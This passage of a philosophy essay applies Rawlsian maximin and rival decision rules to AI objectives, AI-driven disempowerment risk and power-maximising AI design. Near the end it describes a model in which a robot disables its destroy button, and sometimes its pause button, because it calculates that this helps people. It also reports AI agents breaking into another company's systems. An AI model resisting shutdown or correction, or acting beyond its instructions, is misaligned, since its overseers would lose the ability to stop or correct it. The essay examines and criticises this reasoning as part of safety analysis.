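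This doesn't answer all of Harsanyi's examples. A man born with a severe intellectual disability may have worse lifetime prospects than a gifted student under any set of rules, so comparing whole lives still gives him priority. Rawls sets such cases aside by assuming that everyone has normal capacities, but Harsanyi could fairly reply that this assumption has nothing to do with scale.

The hospital example matters for AI because a designer who picks an objective is choosing a rule for what may be millions of decisions. A Rawlsian would make that choice by comparing the prospects that each possible objective would give the least advantaged. The objective that does best by this standard may not itself include any test of who is least advantaged.

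### Gabriel's argument that AI belongs to the basic structure

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Rawls's principles apply to many AI systems. He describes the basic structure as a set of *sociotechnical systems*, in which people and technology together produce stable practices, such as a court using a risk score to decide on bail. Similar software helps decide who receives welfare, public housing or a mortgage, and so affects how society distributes benefits and burdens. Gabriel concludes that principles of justice for these practices also apply to the AI systems within them.

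He takes from Rawls two reasons for holding a practice to such principles. One is that society needs the practice to maintain *background justice*, because many individually acceptable transactions can add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. The other is that the practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances.

Credit scoring seems to meet both conditions. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that a score can increase the risk it is meant to measure. Suppose a lender charges a woman 20 percent instead of 8 percent on a $10,000 loan because her score is low. She owes an extra $1,200 in interest in the first year, which makes her more likely to miss a payment, and a missed payment would lower her score further.

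Gabriel argues from the difference principle that a system may be unjust even if it leaves the worst-off no worse off than before, because it should do as much for them as any alternative design could. A housing system that would cut the poorest applicants' average wait from 30 months to 24 falls short if another feasible system would cut it to 18. He also rejects the idea that developers can ignore inequality and leave governments to redistribute the proceeds, since money paid later may not repair a loss of social standing or self-respect.

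Gabriel makes a good case that designers of such systems owe the public a justification. But a standard for judging a system is not necessarily a good objective for it. Courts belong to the basic structure, yet judges should not decide every contract dispute in favour of the poorer party. They apply the law, and the difference principle helps determine what the law should be. Similarly, a housing system might help the least advantaged most by applying published criteria accurately. Gabriel's argument also concerns income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, so it extends to control over one's own life only if that is a primary good too.

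An AI system that allocates public services meets both of Gabriel's grounds, as does one with influence over a whole economy, for example by directing most large firms' hiring and investment. An AI assistant that serves one person is harder to classify. Gabriel thinks search engines and recommendation systems may well affect people profoundly by shaping what they believe and want, but he finds it less clear that background justice depends on them. He therefore regards the case for extending distributive principles to such systems as inconclusive. They must still be compatible with just institutions. Rawls, for example, did not count the media as part of the basic structure but held that society must organise them in a way that protects the fair value of the political liberties.

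### A maximin rule for self-driving cars

The philosopher Derek Leben had already tried to turn Rawls's theory into a rule for individual decisions by machines in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action the car could take, applies leximin to these probabilities, and chooses at random between actions that leximin ranks equally.

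Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case with one passenger and four pedestrians who have stumbled into the road. If the car brakes and carries straight on, each pedestrian's chance of survival falls from 99 percent to 5 percent. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's chance falls from 99 percent to 1 percent. The algorithm chooses the option with the higher minimum chance of survival, so the car hits the pedestrians. On average, about 1.2 of the five people survive, compared with almost 4 if the car had swerved.

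Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 24 percent chance of survival if the car went straight and a 79 percent chance if it swerved. Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule do not hold here, because the chooser can work out her chances and no one would be satisfied with a minimum of a 5 percent chance of survival.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) uses the original position for a different reason. He sets Rawls's political theory aside and argues that the function of morality is to make self-interested people cooperate, and that they will cooperate if they don't know which of the parties they are. In one of his games, two players get 2 each if they cooperate, but one of them can get 1,000 by leaving the other with nothing. A utilitarian would approve of this exploitation because the total rises from 4 to 1,000, whereas maximin rules it out. A guaranteed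 minimum of 1 for each player would also rule it out, so the game doesn't favor maximin over a guaranteed minimum.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling rejected Leben's algorithm. He noted that survival is a primary good but the probability of survival may not be. If it is not, Leben's choosers are comparing gambles, while Rawls's compare shares of primary goods. This objection is weaker for power, because being able to leave a building is useful even to a person who never leaves it, whereas a 5 percent chance of surviving a crash is worth nothing to someone who dies in it.

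Keeling also relied on a standard condition of expected utility theory, which implies that a small enough chance of something worse cannot outweigh a definite improvement. Maximin and leximin violate this condition whether they compare chances of survival or bits of power. Keeling pointed out that leximin saves the larger group when the outcomes are certain, so if any collision were certain to be fatal, the car would swerve and save the four pedestrians. But if each pedestrian had a 5 percent chance of surviving a collision and the passenger had a 1 percent chance, the car would hit the pedestrians.

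Philosophical Disquisitions also discusses the problem that the algorithm rewards people for being vulnerable. The passenger survives because the wall is slightly more dangerous to him than the car is to the pedestrians. Someone might therefore take fewer precautions, although such crashes are so rare that the incentive is probably negligible. The incentive could be much stronger in the case of power. If an AI system gives help every day to whoever can do least for themselves, a tenant may turn down a training course to stay at the front of the queue. Governments face a similar problem with means-tested benefits, but they can allow for it when they set the rules, whereas an AI system that considered each decision on its own could not.

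Other difficulties arise because collisions differ from most decisions about power. In a crash, someone must immediately bear a grave and perhaps fatal risk, with no chance to appeal and no way to make up for the loss afterwards. Most decisions about power recur, so people can take turns, and a system can correct its mistakes. Leben's book also considers sequences of decisions and applies leximin to every step of a plan. A plan whose lowest figures at successive steps are 4, 7 and 5 ranks above one with 5, −33 and 15, even though the second ends better. Leben does not want to expose the worst-off person to a terrible harm for the sake of later benefits.

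For power, this rule would be too strict. A patient with 5 bits of power who has an operation might have 0 bits for three hours under anaesthetic and 7 bits afterwards, so the rule would favour not operating. Leben lets people's stated preferences change the default values, so the patient could consent. But her consent would not settle whether a system may temporarily reduce someone else's power for the benefit of the group.

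### What a single score leaves out

Rawls opens *A Theory of Justice* with the claim that a greater good for others cannot make up for some people's loss of freedom. A power score has no such rule unless the designer adds one. For example, a benefits agency could identify its least powerful claimants more accurately if its AI system read everyone's messages, and a pure power score would count the loss of privacy only if it made people less able to attain their goals. Gabriel argues that the list of basic liberties should change with technology and may now have to include protection against invasive surveillance. Similarly, according to Philosophical Disquisitions, a self-driving car that took account of how many healthy years each person had left might require people to carry devices that transmit this information.

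Rawls also thought that the distribution of income and wealth should be a matter of *pure procedural justice*, in which a result is fair because people actually followed a fair procedure to reach it. His example is a series of fair bets. Nobody can say in advance how much each gambler should end up with, but any outcome is fair if the bets were fair and voluntary. Dividing a cake is different, because we know in advance that the shares should be equal. Rawls saw a great practical advantage in pure procedural justice, because if the institutions are just, nobody has to keep track of how each person's position changes.

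An AI system that maximises the lowest power score has to keep track of how much power each person has. Suppose two neighbours each have 5 bits of power. One spends ten years saving for a van and a workshop and ends up with 7 bits, while the other spends the same income on travel and ends up with 4. If both have enough and the tax system is fair, Rawls would see nothing to correct. The AI system would keep directing new opportunities to the traveller until the scores were level or someone else had the lowest. Taxes also reduce inequality, but people know the rates in advance and can plan around them.

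A score also requires nothing of citizens, whereas Rawls expected them to have a sense of justice and to uphold their institutions. Gabriel describes a duty to support fair institutions and suggests that developers have corresponding "duties of deployment". If an AI system produced the right distribution regardless of what anyone thought of it, people would receive justice but have little part in maintaining it.

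Harsanyi thought that Rawls expected too much public spirit from citizens, since whole societies reach such a high level of it only for short periods, such as during revolutions or very popular wars. He added that people who press their own interests at least know what those interests are, whereas distant millionaires who campaign on behalf of steelworkers may be quite wrong about what the steelworkers need. An AI system that looks after people's power without asking them is in much the same position as the millionaires. So even someone who shares Harsanyi's doubts about public spirit has reason to let people tell the system what matters to them.

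### Rights and agreements

Designers could respond by limiting the system to actions that leave everyone's vote, privacy and right of appeal intact. Among those, it would choose the action that most improves the lowest position. This would restore much of the priority of liberty, since no gain in power could justify a violation. The designers would still need a rule for conflicts between rights, as when one resident's right to inspect the records behind a decision threatens another's privacy. The limits would not restore pure procedural justice, because the system would still be adjusting individual positions within them.

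Alternatively, the public could choose the objective. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should follow the agreements that the people affected would reach under fair conditions. They see this as a way to prevent one party from imposing its values on everyone else. Real negotiations are slow and expensive, so a system would often have to approximate them, for example by simulating a negotiation with models of the people involved or applying a rule from an earlier agreement. It would choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the value of the resources it uses.

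To define the benefit, Levine and colleagues suggest the *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash. For each person, one takes the gain in utility compared with what that person would have without an agreement, and then multiplies these gains together. If each bit of power counts as one unit of utility, the three policies for four people compare as follows:

| What each person has without an agreement | Policy A (1, 8, 8, 8) | Policy B (3, 5, 5, 5) | Policy C (4, 4, 4, 4) |
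|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 512 | 375 | 256 |
| 1 bit | 0 | 128 | 81 |
| 3 bits | the first person refuses | 0 | 1 |

Policy A ranks first if people start with nothing, policy B if they start with 1 bit, and policy C if they start with 3 bits. The priority that the Nash product gives to the least powerful person therefore depends on where people start. Maximising the product also favours people who can do well without an agreement. If two people can divide 10 bits, and would have 4 and 0 bits if they failed to agree, the product is highest when they get 7 and 3 respectively.

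Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to remove this kind of bargaining advantage. Levine and colleagues mention choice behind a veil as another method a system could use, and they accept that one could define the ideal agreement differently, for instance as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A contractualist system could therefore be Rawlsian, but only if its designers made it so.

A simulated agreement also gives citizens no active part. A woman has not accepted a rule just because a system predicts that she would, and she may never learn that the system consulted a model of her. Levine and colleagues think actual bargaining matters most in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. They point to citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the population discusses a question and recommends a policy. Such an assembly might well reject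 maximin, since most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups preferred a high average with a guaranteed minimum.

Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract between people and AI agents, but such a contract would not settle how people should share power with one another.

### How much of the argument survives in each case

Very little of the argument for maximin applies to an assistant that books one man's appointments. He can expect it to work for him, within limits that protect other people. But when many people use such assistants, problems of background justice can still arise. Suppose a clinic releases 40 appointments each morning for 200 patients, and 60 of them have assistants that book within a second. The other 140 never get an appointment, although each assistant only does what its user could have done by hand. If every assistant tried to help the least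 powerful patient instead, it would need information about all 200, and all 60 might give way to the same person. It would be easier for the clinic to draw lots, giving every patient a one-in-five chance. The assistants would then only have to follow the clinic's rule and avoid taking basic abilities away from bystanders.

When an AI system allocates public services, the Rawlsian argument still applies as a standard for the agency's rules. A housing office choosing how to allocate flats should ask which rule would give the least advantaged the best prospects, and it should be able to explain the answer to them. Its AI system should then apply that rule consistently. Suppose a woman reaches the top of the list after six years, and the system estimates that a new applicant has 0.1 bits less power than she has. A system that maximised the lowest score would give the flat to the new applicant.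 The woman could fairly object that she had met the published conditions and planned her life around them. The office can give priority to people in urgent need, but it should say so in the rules. Gabriel adds that those who develop and deploy such systems should test them beforehand and explain their performance in non-technical terms.

The argument applies most directly to a system that affects wages, credit and investment throughout a society, because its decisions shape the lifetime prospects of whole groups, and Rawls wanted to compare those prospects. If control is a primary good, any choice between designs should give heavy weight to the effect on the group with the least control. But the authority to set the system's objective is itself a political power, which Rawls wanted citizens to share as equals. No increase in that group's control could therefore justify leaving this authority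 to the company that built the system.

The maximin objective also handles future generations poorly. Harsanyi pointed out that if technical progress will make later generations richer anyway, the difference principle forbids the present generation to save anything for them, because saving takes from the poorer to give to the richer. The same would happen with power. Suppose the least powerful people today have 3 bits, and their grandchildren will have at least 6 even if nobody invests. A project that took 0.1 bits from today's least powerful people would then be wrong under maximin, even if it gave every later generation 10 bits. Utilitarian calculations can go too far the other way, and Harsanyi noted that Frank Ramsey's 1928 model can require a society to save more than half its income. Rawls did not apply the difference principle between generations but relied on a separate principle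 of saving, and an AI system with influence over a whole economy would need one too.

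## Whether fear of being disempowered by AI strengthens the case for maximin

An AI system with influence over a whole economy might take power away from nearly everyone, which would be worse than dividing it unfairly. This *disempowerment*, a large and possibly permanent loss of power, seems to fit Rawls's conditions for the maximin rule better than a low income does. Its probability is hard to estimate, most people would find it intolerable, and someone who already has a decent life may see little in AI that is worth the risk. Fear of AI might therefore strengthen the argument from the maximin rule, although Rawls came to rely on that argument less and less.

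### A risky plan and a safe one

Suppose a society can develop AI in two ways. Plan X gives everyone 10 bits of power, or 1,024 attainable outcomes, but has a probability p of permanently reducing everyone to 0 bits. Plan Y relies on weaker systems and gives everyone 4 bits, or 16 outcomes, for certain.

A chooser who follows the maximin rule compares 0 bits with 4 and rejects plan X whenever p is above zero, whether p is one in two or one in a billion.

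A chooser who maximises expected utility can also be very cautious. With the utility function u = −2^(−I) from the discussion of Harsanyi, plan Y is worth −1/16 and plan X is worth −(1 − p)/1024 − p. She refuses plan X when

p > 63/1023 ≈ 6.2%.

If her utility is −2^(−ξI), this threshold falls quickly as her aversion to risk grows:

| ξ | She refuses plan X when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 60% |
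| 0.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.39% |
| 3 | 0.024% |

At ξ = 2, she gives up 64 times as many options to avoid a 1-in-250 chance of losing them all, so she can strongly fear disempowerment without following the maximin rule.

No real plan is as safe as plan Y is assumed to be. Weaker systems can also go wrong, and another country may build stronger ones. Suppose plan Y carries a 1 percent chance that everyone falls to 0 bits, and plan X a 50 percent chance. Both plans then have the same worst outcome, so the maximin rule ranks them equally. The expected-utility chooser with ξ = 1 still refuses plan X, and would refuse it at any risk above about 7.1 percent. People who fear disempowerment mainly want to make it less likely, but under the maximin rule a lower probability doesn't improve a plan's ranking unless it falls to exactly zero.

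### Estimates of the probability

Rawls's first condition is that choosers cannot reliably estimate probabilities. Several groups have tried to estimate the risks from AI, though they answered different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from the institute's expert panel. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a survey of more than 270 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

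| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Future AI advances wiping out humanity or leaving it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at the Harvard event, beforehand | An adapted version of the same question | median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of all people within five years | median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if it progresses rapidly |
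| Experts in the MIT survey | More than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards | 10% |

The chooser with ξ = 1 would accept plan X if she relied on the AI researchers' median answer, but refuse it if she relied on their mean answer, which is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of its pessimism.

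None of these figures is the p in the example. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment, while the expert panel's question counts only deaths, so a future in which everyone survived but nobody could influence anything would not count as a catastrophe. A chooser also needs to know how much more risk one plan carries than another. The panel's forecasts come closest to this, because they distinguish slow from rapid progress. If one nevertheless used them as the risks of plans Y and X, the chooser would narrowly refuse plan X on the 2100 figures (2 and 10 percent) and accept it on the 2050 figures (1 and 5 percent).

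Individual researchers' estimates do not provide a firmer basis. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gives no number. NDTV gives the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, as 10 percent, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives it as 10 to 20 percent, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50 percent. These figures may refer to different periods or outcomes. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone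 who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Part of the disagreement may come from how much people know about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts with strong machine learning skills had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. The wording of survey questions may also contribute. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that the AI Impacts survey's wording encourages people to regard AI as an existential threat.

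Rawls's first condition therefore holds reasonably well. But a person without probabilities can still follow rules other than maximin. Besides maximin and equal probabilities, *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* describes the statistician Leonard Savage's rule of *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If people choose plan X and disaster follows, they lose the 4 bits that plan Y would have given them. If they choose plan Y and plan X would have gone well, they lose 6 bits. Counted in bits, the largest regret is smaller for plan X, so the rule selects it.

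| Rule | Every bit counts the same | u = −2^(−I) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Y | Y |
| Equal probabilities | X | Y |
| Minimax regret | X | Y |

All three rules favour plan Y with the cautious utility function, but only maximin does if every bit counts the same. The case for plan Y therefore comes mostly from how bad it is to have no power, and relatively little from ignorance of the probabilities.

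People do dislike unknown odds. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* describes an experiment with two urns, one containing 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and the other containing 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or white wins $10, although no single estimate of the second urn's contents would justify both choices. Maximin does not explain this preference either, because it ranks the two urns equally, as it did Harsanyi's election bets.

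Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that fits such choices better. A person considers a range of probabilities, calculates an option's expected utility for each, and judges the option by the lowest result. Someone who thought that p lay between 1 and 20 percent would refuse plan X at ξ = 1, because 20 percent is above the threshold, while someone whose range was 0.1 to 5 percent would accept it. A person can use this rule without knowing the exact probability and still treat a one-in-a-billion chance differently from a one-in-two chance.

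### Gains above the minimum

The second condition is that people care little about what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum. AI could make this condition easier to meet if it produced enormous wealth. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn point out that many aims are *resource-satiable*, meaning that a modest amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. If total resources are very large, a tiny share is enough. Suppose AI multiplied the world's output by a thousand. One percent of the new output, divided equally, would give each person ten times today's average income. That would pay for good health care, a comfortable home and plenty of free time, and a further tenfold increase would matter much less.

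Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use this point to argue for distributing the benefits widely, since almost everyone's satiable aims would take very few resources to meet. They also think everyone whom AI development puts at risk should receive a share as compensation. This second argument does not need a veil of ignorance, because people who know who they are can still object to bearing a risk for someone else's profit.

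Other aims are competitive. Suppose a woman is bidding against her neighbour for the last plot of land beside a lake. If her income rises tenfold while her neighbour's rises a thousandfold, she becomes more likely to lose the auction. Political influence is also competitive when money buys it, as is safety from a neighbour who might use force. For these aims, a small share of a very large total can be worth less than a larger share of today's total.

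Satiable aims support a guaranteed minimum and make it easier to provide everyone with enough, but they also make raising that minimum further less important. Competitive aims support limits on how far anyone can get ahead, or equal shares of political power, which Rawls already required. A policy that raised the lowest income from ten to eleven times today's average while letting one company buy every election would satisfy the maximin objective if the measure of people's positions left out political influence.

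The second condition is plausible for someone healthy and secure, but a society cannot assume it holds for everyone. A man with an incurable disease does not have a satisfactory minimum under plan Y if only plan X would produce a treatment.

### Losing control gradually and permanently

Disempowerment seems to meet Rawls's third condition, that some alternatives are intolerable, most clearly when people cannot recover from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system seizing control. Governments and markets serve people's interests partly because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers.

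A government that gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages has a good reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If AI systems take over most of the work and nearly all the revenue comes from the few companies that own them, the government loses this reason. People can still vote for schools and hospitals, but politicians who no longer depend on their work or their taxes have less to lose by ignoring them. The companies can then use their influence to get laws passed that speed up the replacement of human workers. Each firm may have a sensible motive to automate, since one that refuses will probably lose business to one that does.

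*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a summary in which the danger comes from interactions between several social systems, each moving away from human influence. The loss could be permanent because people would have given up the means of reversing it. A strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers, and a revolt has little chance against automated police. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the L.A. Times that people are already handing over more and more power as AI automates the economy. A co-author of the work wrote in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, and called for an international ban on more powerful AI systems.

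Kulveit and his co-authors identify a believable mechanism but do not show how strong it is. Many states that live on oil revenue are autocracies, which gives the mechanism some support. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also keep a good deal of political influence without doing much paid work. People may therefore be able to protect themselves by securing their political rights before they lose their economic importance.

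It is also unclear whether people would find a gradual loss of power intolerable. They might have excellent food, medicine and entertainment, and several bits of power over their private lives, but none over their society or how it was governed. Rawls would say they had lost their equal political liberties, which no amount of comfort could replace, though someone who cared only about private choices might hardly object.

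Permanence is a good reason for caution, and expected utility can account for it. If the loss under plan X lasted five years out of fifty, and every year counted equally, the chooser with ξ = 1 would refuse the plan only if p exceeded about 62 percent. If the loss lasted all fifty years, the threshold would fall to 6.2 percent. Under maximin, a chooser who looked at each year separately would refuse the plan over even a short loss.

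### A loss for everyone and a loss for some

Under plan X, everyone has the same power in every possible future, so there is no inequality between people for the maximin objective to correct. To apply the objective to an uncertain plan, a designer has to decide how to combine the futures. If she averages each person's power over them, everyone can expect 10 × (1 − p) bits under plan X and 4 under plan Y. Plan X then scores higher as long as p is below 60 percent, because the objective includes no penalty for risk. A designer who adopts the maximin objective because she fears disempowerment could therefore accept a very dangerous plan.

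Another plan, Z, gives 90 percent of people 10 bits for certain and leaves the other 10 percent, everyone in one poor region, with 0. Maximin ranks plan Y above plan Z because the lowest figure in plan Y is 4 instead of 0. A floor of 1 bit would also rule out plan Z.

Behind Harsanyi's veil, plan Z is equivalent to plan X with p = 10 percent, since each chooser has a 90 percent chance of 10 bits and a 10 percent chance of none. The chooser with ξ = 1 refuses both. Her calculation leaves out two differences between the plans. Under plan Z, some people gain while others lose, so the losers can complain that it is unfair. They may also recover some of their power, because the other 90 percent of the population could still help them. If plan X fails, no one has gained at anyone else's expense, but no one is left with the power to repair the damage.

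AI could shift power from most people to a few, or end human control altogether. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. In such a country, officials and their allies would gain power while most citizens lost it. Concern for the least powerful person is a direct reason to oppose this. Preventing an accident that ends human control everywhere is a different problem, which requires a rule about how much risk to accept.

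Heitzig and Potham give their AI objective separate parameters for these two problems, ξ for inequality between people and ρ for uncertainty, but the separation is incomplete. Only ξ affects the threshold for a loss that is certain to fall on some people, as under plan Z. The threshold for a loss that everyone shares depends on the product of ξ, ρ and η, the aversion to changes in power over time. With all three at 1, their system ranks plan Y above plan X when p exceeds 6.2 percent. If a designer raises ξ to 2 to protect the worst-off, the threshold for the shared risk falls to 0.39 percent unless she lowers ρ or η. She may want both kinds of caution, but she has to justify each separately.

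### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Governments often appeal to a *precautionary principle*, which says roughly that they need not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. Critics find this principle either too vague to guide anyone or so strict that it would forbid almost everything. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting it to cases where Rawls's three conditions hold, and following the maximin rule in those cases. He added a fourth requirement, that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that people do not have to guard against every imaginable disaster. His main example was climate change.

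Maximin works well for some decisions about AI. Suppose a country considers letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody can reliably estimate how often the system would make a mistake, and a single mistake could be catastrophic. Using it would save only a few minutes over a human decision. The government can leave the decision with people without first agreeing on the probability of a mistake. A ban on all advanced AI is much harder to justify this way, because people disagree about whether giving up its benefits would be a large loss.

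The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that Gardiner's principle risks being trivial, because people obviously should avoid a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Critics of Rawls have made much the same complaint about his second condition. But Gardiner's principle can still be useful when people would give up little and yet argue for years over the exact probability, because it implies that they can decide before settling that argument.

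Gardiner's fourth requirement, that the outcome be realistic, brings back some of the difficulty. An outcome is realistic only if its probability is not negligible, so people who apply Gardiner's principle still need at least a rough estimate of that probability. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that predictions of extinction, like other scientific claims, must be open to disproof. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But the L.A. Times reports that a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems this summer. This makes it a realistic possibility that AI systems will act harmfully outside their instructions, though it does not show that such an act could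 end human control.

Sunstein also objected to stricter versions of the precautionary principle because there are risks on every side. A society that slowed AI might face a pandemic without a vaccine that AI could have helped to design. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert attributed about 30 percent of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is slow, and 67 percent if it is rapid. On that estimate, most of the risk under slow progress would have other causes. If every path includes some realistic catastrophe, the maximin rule cannot choose between the paths, and people have to compare how likely and how bad the catastrophes are.

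### An AI system as the guarantor

One possible response to these dangers is to build an AI system that guarantees everyone's power. To protect people against a determined government or company, it would have to be stronger than either. A system that strong could also disempower everyone if its designers made a mistake or if someone took control of it. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that the system would turn against the people it protects, the chance of this happening at least once in fifty years would be about 39 percent. To keep that below 6.2 percent, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.13 percent or less.

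People would therefore want to be able to stop the system. Heitzig and Potham studied this in a model with one person and one AI system, the robot. The robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can enable or disable each. An enabled button adds to the person's power because it gives them another choice. But the person has less power while the robot is paused, and permanently loses its help if they destroy it. The robot assumes that the person will press each button with some probability at every step.

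For most values of these probabilities, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. Heitzig and Potham explain in the 2025 version that the robot enables the destroy button only if it thinks the person is very unlikely to use it. The robot may disable even the pause button if it believes it is helping the person a great deal.

The 2026 version gives an example in which the person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. If there is a real chance that the person would destroy the robot, it disables the destroy button, and it keeps the pause button only if the probability of a pause is below about 1 in 11 at each step. However, the calculation treats 100 and 90 as if they were numbers of options, whereas the model defines power in bits. In bits, the pause button halves the person's disempowerment term, 2^(−I), while a pause that costs 10 bits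 multiplies it by 1,024. With ξ and η at 1, the robot then keeps the pause button only if

p < 1/(γ(2^d − 1)),

where p is now the probability of a pause, d is the number of bits that the robot's help adds, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and d = 3, the limit is about 14 percent. With d = 10 it is about 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000.

The pause button is thus least secure when people most want to use it and when the robot's estimate of how much it helps is highest. Both would be true of a powerful system that had malfunctioned without detecting it. If its model of the world were too optimistic, it would overestimate d and disable the button because it calculated that doing so would benefit the person. A rule that the system may never interfere with the button would be safer than an incentive that depends on the system's own estimates.

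The system could also gain more power than the people it helps. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a robot does research and tells a person everything it finds, but only the robot can understand some of the results, so it gains more power than the person does. They think it debatable whether this is a problem, provided that people gain power too. They also do not consider it clearly undesirable for the robot to refuse to let people destroy or pause it, because it does so only when this increases people's aggregate power by Heitzig and Potham's measure.

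This defence is reasonable if the measure and the robot's model are accurate. But it does not answer the fear of disempowerment, which is largely a fear that the measure or the model is wrong. Someone with 10 bits of power that depend on a much stronger system continuing to cooperate is less secure than someone with 10 bits that nobody can take away. The score reflects this difference only if the model includes a chance that the system will stop cooperating.

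Heitzig and Potham suggest having the system assume that at each step it might break down, or become corrupted and start working to reduce people's power instead of increasing it. A system that expected this might avoid making people dependent on it and leave them better able to stop it. Someone would still have to choose the probability of corruption, and Heitzig and Potham do not calculate how these precautions would change the result for the buttons.

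The danger that the guarantor poses is a reason to prefer a modest guarantee. Courts and inspectors can enforce a right to leave a building or refuse an operation without measuring everyone's power, and several independent bodies can share the task. A single system that tried to raise the lowest level of power as far as possible would have a reason to resist being paused. Suppose ninety-nine of the hundred people it serves want to pause it for a day because they suspect a fault. If the least powerful person depends on its help and a pause would reduce her power further, maximin favours keeping the system running, however small her loss.
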